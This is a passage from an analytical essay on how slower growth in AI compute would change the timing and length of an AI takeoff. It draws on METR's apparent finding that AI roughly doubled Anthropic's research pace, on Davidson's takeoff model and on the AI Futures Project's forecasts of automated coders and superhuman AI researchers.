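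The baseline may also exaggerate the change. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 could have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal. The AECI, like the tests on which progress sped up in 2024, also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work.

However, some of the growth rates that METR examined had recently risen again, and AECI scores have sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

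Readers cannot evaluate most of this themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In an explanation reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and say which of them depended on the missing material. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though he found it hard to say exactly how much.

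The missing evidence might have shown how METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. METR was well placed to judge because it had compute figures for many parts of the training process, but outsiders cannot repeat its calculation. Its statement also covers only training, so it does not exclude faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments or for running its AI assistants.

Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity are much weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. The AI Futures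 Project's estimate of the value of coding labour illustrates the second point. If a hundredfold increase in coding labour only doubles research effort, a twelvefold increase raises it by about 45%.

In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also poor judges of their own speed. METR's experiments timed open-source programmers on tasks with and without AI. Using AI tools from early 2025 made tasks take 19% longer. In a later round, which METR (2026) described in February, AI reduced task time by 18% for programmers from the first study and 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero effect. The true gain may have been larger, because programmers who found AI most useful tended to stay out of the experiment or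 leave out the tasks where it helped most. Some of them reported very large speed-ups, but METR had already found such reports quite unreliable.

These doubts are more about how large the acceleration was and what caused it than about whether it happened. The 95% interval for the AECI starts at 1.5, and the cruder calculation from public scores gives a similar result. Anthropic also had no obvious reason to help METR exaggerate the effect of AI while its chief executive was calling for slower progress. Several forecasters moved their dates forward after reading the report.

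### Why the record does not test a slowdown

Capability growth sped up in 2024 and at Anthropic, but growth in training compute did not speed up enough to explain either change. Capability therefore does not depend on training compute in a fixed way, at least over periods of a year or two. In the identity introduced at the start, capability grew faster while C kept growing at about the same rate. So either A grew faster, or each order of magnitude of effective compute brought more capability, or something outside the identity, such as longer thinking, contributed.

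The evidence does not rule out the weaker claim that progress would slow if compute growth slowed. Measuring that effect would require a period when compute growth changed, and there has not been one at the frontier. Epoch AI still estimates that compute spending is growing 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× a year at Anthropic. Both accelerations took place in laboratories that were adding chips very quickly, and both relied on those chips. Reasoning models need chips to generate longer chains of reasoning, and the AI assistants that now do part of the research need them too.

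Even the closest cases don't fully test whether slower compute growth slows capability gains. GPT-5 had a smaller training run than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's other compute kept growing. Chinese developers have fewer chips, but they can learn from American models. Anthropic's delay to its next large run is too short to affect algorithmic progress much. A real test would require both training and experiment compute to grow more slowly at several leading laboratories for two or three years, with no rival still scaling for them to learn from.

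Until then, one can only compare the size of the recent acceleration with the size of the possible slowdown. In the worked example, effective compute growth slows by 43% if algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. If Anthropic's rate of progress fell by 43% from 1.9 times its old rate, it would still be 8% faster than before October 2025. If the acceleration was only 1.3×, at the low end of METR's range, the same slowdown would make its progress about a quarter slower than before.

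## How slower compute growth changes the timing of takeoff

Slower compute growth could postpone the start of takeoff and make takeoff last longer. Both effects depend on when compute growth slows and how much of the research AI is doing by then.

### Distance divided by speed

Tom Davidson's 2023 study for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to when it could automate all of them. The study weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could automate the tasks profitably, and within a year if they made it a priority. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson chose 20% because a single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, while AI at 50% might already have transformed the economy.

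The distance between these two points is the extra effective compute that developers need to train the more capable AI. The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run. So

**length of takeoff = distance in OOMs / OOMs gained per year**

Davidson's best guess for the distance was four OOMs. At the three speeds of the worked example, it takes this long to cross:

| Case | Speed (OOMs per year) | Time to cross 4 OOMs |
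|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 1.18 | 3.4 years |
| Only compute slows | 0.88 | 4.6 years |
| Algorithms slow with it | 0.67 | 6.0 years |

Uncertainty about the distance affects the timing more than the slowdown does. Davidson thought anything from one to eight OOMs was plausible. At the fastest of these speeds, one OOM takes 10 months and eight take almost seven years.

Some of the evidence for a short distance comes from biology. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees. A language model with three times the parameters, trained on three times the text, takes about ten times the compute, so one OOM might be enough. But this comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI is much better at some tasks than at others. In a companion essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson noted that language models seemed likely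 to master some benchmarks with about four OOMs less compute than others. Tasks across the whole economy probably vary even more. Simple machines may have taken over more than 80% of the mental work people did in 1700, most of it on farms, without coming close to doing the rest.

Davidson's rough calculation already included a compute slowdown. It assumed effective compute would grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once the largest training run could no longer take a bigger share of the world's AI chips. At an average of 0.5, growing by four orders of magnitude would take eight years. At a constant 0.7, it would take less than six.

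### When AI does part of the research

The rough calculation leaves out help from AI. A fuller simulation, which also includes more bottlenecks, gave 12 years without that help and 5 years with it. In the simulation, AI speeds up work on algorithms and chips, and makes the economy richer, which pays for larger training runs. When Davidson ran it many times with randomly drawn inputs, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

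AI's effect on the pace of AI research starts small and grows as AI takes over more tasks. Davidson's conservative guess was that AI at the 20% mark would speed up research by about 1.3×, and a more aggressive guess was 1.8×.

To see how this changes the effect of a compute slowdown, suppose algorithms improve at their usual rate while AI crosses the first order of magnitude, twice as fast during the second, four times as fast during the third and eight times as fast during the fourth.

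| Part of the distance | No slowdown | Only compute slows | Algorithms slow with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First OOM | 10.2 months | 13.7 months | 17.9 months |
| Second OOM | 7.3 months | 8.9 months | 12.7 months |
| Third OOM | 4.6 months | 5.2 months | 8.1 months |
| Fourth OOM | 2.7 months | 2.8 months | 4.7 months |
| Whole takeoff | 2.1 years | 2.6 years | 3.6 years |

*Illustrative figures for the worked example.*

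If only compute growth slows, takeoff now takes about six months longer, instead of 14. Most of the delay comes in the first order of magnitude, when compute growth still contributes more than half of the speed of progress. By the fourth, algorithms contribute about 85%, and slower compute growth adds less than a week.

In the last column, however, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, and takeoff takes 76% longer whether or not AI helps with the research. AI's help does cut the delay from 2.6 years to 1.6, because the whole process is faster. AI labour therefore protects takeoff from a compute slowdown only to the extent that the labour doesn't need extra chips.

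### Coding, research taste and self-improvement

Davidson's simulation divides research into many tasks and tracks the share that AI can do. The AI Futures Project's model, described in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, instead tracks two skills, coding and research taste. The group's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, and the forecaster Eli Lifland each run it with their own settings.

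In the stage that ends with the Automated Coder, the forecasters estimate how much effective compute AI needs before it can replace a leading company's whole coding staff. They originally did this by choosing a time horizon and extending METR's trend until AI reached it. But nobody knows which time horizon is long enough, and since August 2026 the group has preferred to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). More compute allows larger training runs, which raise effective compute directly, and more experiments, which lead to better algorithms.

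The next stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which fully automates AI research. The missing skill is research taste. In the model, each OOM of effective compute improves AI's taste by a fixed number of standard deviations, measured against human researchers. AI replaces the weakest researchers first, so the company's average taste rises slowly until AI overtakes most of the staff, and then much faster. Progress depends on

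**research effort = research taste × rate of experiments**

Growth in training compute improves research taste, and growth in experiment compute allows faster experimentation. Automated coders also speed up experiments, but by less as chips become scarcer.

After that, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Along the way it becomes superintelligent, which the group defines as having twice the lead over the best humans that they have over the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task. If taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Takeoff may then last only months, and slower compute growth would hardly affect it. Otherwise, the acceleration fades and AI needs more chips to reach superintelligence.

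In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance that AI would get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year, and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these estimates to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips. This takes longer to have an effect than better software, but it could reverse a compute slowdown within a few years.

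### When compute stops growing

Simulations with the AI Futures Model cover a case where training and experiment compute both stop growing, which is much harsher than the slowdown in the worked example. The simulations use settings from when Kokotajlo's version of the model forecast that the Automated Coder would arrive in 2030.

| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder | From there to superintelligence | Superintelligence |
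|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years | 2031 |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years | about 2035 |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years | 2044 or later |

Stopping compute growth two years later brings the Automated Coder forward by about eight years. This is because the laboratory keeps its existing chips when growth stops, so the loss of compute starts at zero and builds up only as the chips it would have added fail to arrive.

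The group estimates that ten times the experiment compute multiplies research effort by 2.5, which gives a rough idea of how fast this happens. The table below applies the estimate to two cases. In the first, compute growth stops completely after running at 3× a year. The second is the worked example, where growth drops from 5× to 2.5×.

| Years later | Experiment compute after a stop | Research effort after a stop | Experiment compute in the worked example | Research effort in the worked example |
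|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 65% | 50% | 76% |
| 2 | 11% | 42% | 25% | 58% |
| 3 | 4% | 27% | 13% | 44% |

*Percentages of what the laboratory would have had without the change, with the same labour.*

In either case, the laboratory keeps its chips and continues to gain researchers, so its research effort falls only relative to what it would otherwise have been. Algorithmic progress slows even less at first, because a laboratory with fewer chips has found fewer of the available improvements, and the next ones are easier to find.

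If compute growth stops at the start of 2027, three years before the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive, progress slows for two reasons. About half of the growth in effective compute comes from larger training runs, and that half ends immediately. The other half comes from better algorithms, which improve at about half their normal pace on average over the next 12 years. Effective compute therefore grows at about a quarter of its original rate, so the three years of progress take 12.

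Suppose instead that growth stops at the start of 2029, when the Automated Coder would be only about 1.2 years away with continued growth. By then the laboratory has had two more years to add chips, and with experiment compute growing 2–3× a year, it has four to nine times as many. AI is also doing more of the coding. Reaching the Automated Coder takes 2.2 years after growth stops, a delay of one year.

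The same stop in compute growth makes the step from the Automated Coder to superintelligence about three times as long. By then, compute has already been flat for more than two years. AI also supplies plenty of coders, but they need experiments to run, and in the model extra coding labour alone can never raise research effort more than 15-fold. The true effect could be even larger, because the simulations leave out automated chip design and production, which would speed up takeoff if compute could still grow.

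These dates are not current forecasts, and the long delays depend partly on the model's assumptions about how much experiments limit research. If AI could get much more information from each experiment than the model allows, stopping compute growth would delay takeoff less.

### Short delays and lasting slowdowns

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next large training run is a much smaller change. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, about 5–7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

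The estimate assumes that only the pretraining run waits while research and development continue. Researchers can use their chips and existing models during the delay to improve the methods for the run. If algorithms improve 3× a year, six weeks of progress makes a run of the same size about 14% more effective. A delay that also stopped research would set progress back much more.

Anthropic also plans to experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how much such waits would delay the automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

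| Wait for each new model | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

*Median estimates. Lifland's figures assume that developers keep to the wait throughout takeoff.*

A 14-day wait has more effect than a six-week delay to one run because it applies to every new model. Each model reaches researchers late, so the models they build with its help are late too, and the delays accumulate. But a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by only about twice as long. Gould and Bostock point out that researchers continue to work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small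 improvement to a model.

Even losing a large part of the existing stock of chips would cause a shorter delay than one might expect, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the last. ChinaTalk makes this point about American laboratories that might give up some of their compute. A laboratory that lost half its chips would lose 0.30 OOMs of compute. If its compute then grew 5× a year again, it would return to its old level in about five months. At 2.5× a year, it would take about nine months.

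A lasting cut in the growth rate causes a delay that keeps getting longer. In the worked example, each year at the slower rate puts a laboratory about three months further behind where it would have been, so after four years it is about a year behind. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, the laboratory falls about five months further behind each year instead.

### The forecasts of November 2026

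How much any of this matters depends on when takeoff begins, and the AI Futures Project now expects it sooner than before. In December 2025, a new version of its model put full coding automation three to five years later than the April 2025 version had. But by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, 2026). Progress on METR's time horizon had been faster than they expected, and Kokotajlo had been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

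The largest change followed METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the part due to AI at 1.7×, since METR's figures imply a pace of 2× with AI and 1.2× without it. In the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over its own development in 2027. A factor of 1.7 in November 2026 is five months ahead of that scenario.

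Kokotajlo and his coauthors all now think that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, runs that match the 1.7× | February 2027 |
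| Recent growth in AI's research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per ECI point continues | July or December 2027 |
| Recent automation of Anthropic's research tasks continues | late 2027 |
| Growth in the productivity gains that staff report continues | mid-2028 |

The February date is the earliest because its estimate allows for further acceleration as AI takes over more research, whereas the simple extrapolation of research taste assumes a constant pace. In the typical run that matches the 1.7× speed-up, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The date moves later if the runs must also match an estimated 1.2× speed-up in May, which suggests that AI's contribution has been growing more slowly than in most of these runs.

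If the new forecasts are right, most possible causes of a compute slowdown will come too late to affect the start of takeoff. The chips available in 2027 depend largely on decisions companies have already made, and the delays that Whitfill and colleagues projected come from a slowdown that begins only around 2028.

### How far to trust the new dates

Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. A bigger concern is that their own model had not predicted anything like this. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7× or more in November. Keeping only the runs that match therefore means relying on combinations of settings that the forecasters had thought unlikely three months earlier. They looked for what had gone wrong in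 the model but reached no firm conclusion.

The methods in the table also share much of their evidence, most of it from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. METR said it would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3×. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, progress without AI would be 1.06 times as fast as before, and AI's own contribution would be about 1.2×, which is no more than the forecasters assumed for May. The published report does little to help readers judge which end of METR's range is more plausible. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who objected that it "is missing too much".

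Data from other companies also suggest slower progress on ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares these forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would imply. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers that a program can check, while real research is messier. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on benchmarks, since a Superhuman AI Researcher has to handle the messy parts too. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, so his comparison does not rule out faster progress there.

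In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that others are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median forecast moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months, so it could also move back if the next few models disappoint.

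If takeoff came around 2030, compute growth would matter much more. By then, the fall in AI share prices in autumn 2026 might have reduced the number of installed chips, and the long lead times for new factories could be limiting growth.

### Why an early takeoff tends to be a fast one

Davidson found a strong relationship between how hard human-level AI is to develop and how long takeoff lasts. If AI that can do every cognitive task needs only three orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest run, then going from 20% to 100% of tasks can take at most three orders of magnitude. So if human-level AI is easier to develop, takeoff comes sooner and is shorter.

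His probabilities show how much difference this makes. His main forecast used a median estimate of 10^36 FLOP to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020. He also gave figures for a median of 10^31 FLOP.

| Length of takeoff | Chance if the median is 10^36 FLOP | Chance if the median is 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 40% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 70% |
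| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 90% |

An early takeoff also leaves more room for reallocation. If the largest training run uses 1% of the world's AI chips when takeoff begins, developers could in principle make it a hundred times larger without any new chips. That would cover two of the four OOMs in Davidson's best guess for the whole distance. If the largest runs already use most of the world's chips when takeoff begins, developers have to wait for factories to make more.

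Later takeoffs tend to be slower, but postponing takeoff would not always slow it down. Part of the relationship exists because an easy problem leads to both an early start and a short distance to cover, and a delay would not make the problem harder. If developers agreed to wait but kept buying chips, they would have more chips when takeoff began. They could then run more AI researchers and experiments from the start, and takeoff might be faster than if they had not waited.

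Slower compute growth limits both how many chips have accumulated by the time takeoff begins and how quickly developers can add more afterwards. A takeoff that begins in 2027 could be over before compute growth slows much. If takeoff begins in the 2030s, compute might grow by only 1.4× a year, the rate Nesov expected once spending stopped rising. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, effective compute would grow only about 0.25 OOMs a year without help from AI. Crossing four OOMs would then take about 16 years, compared with 3.4 at the original pace. AIs doing research would have to make up nearly all of the difference, using a stock of chips that was growing much more slowly.
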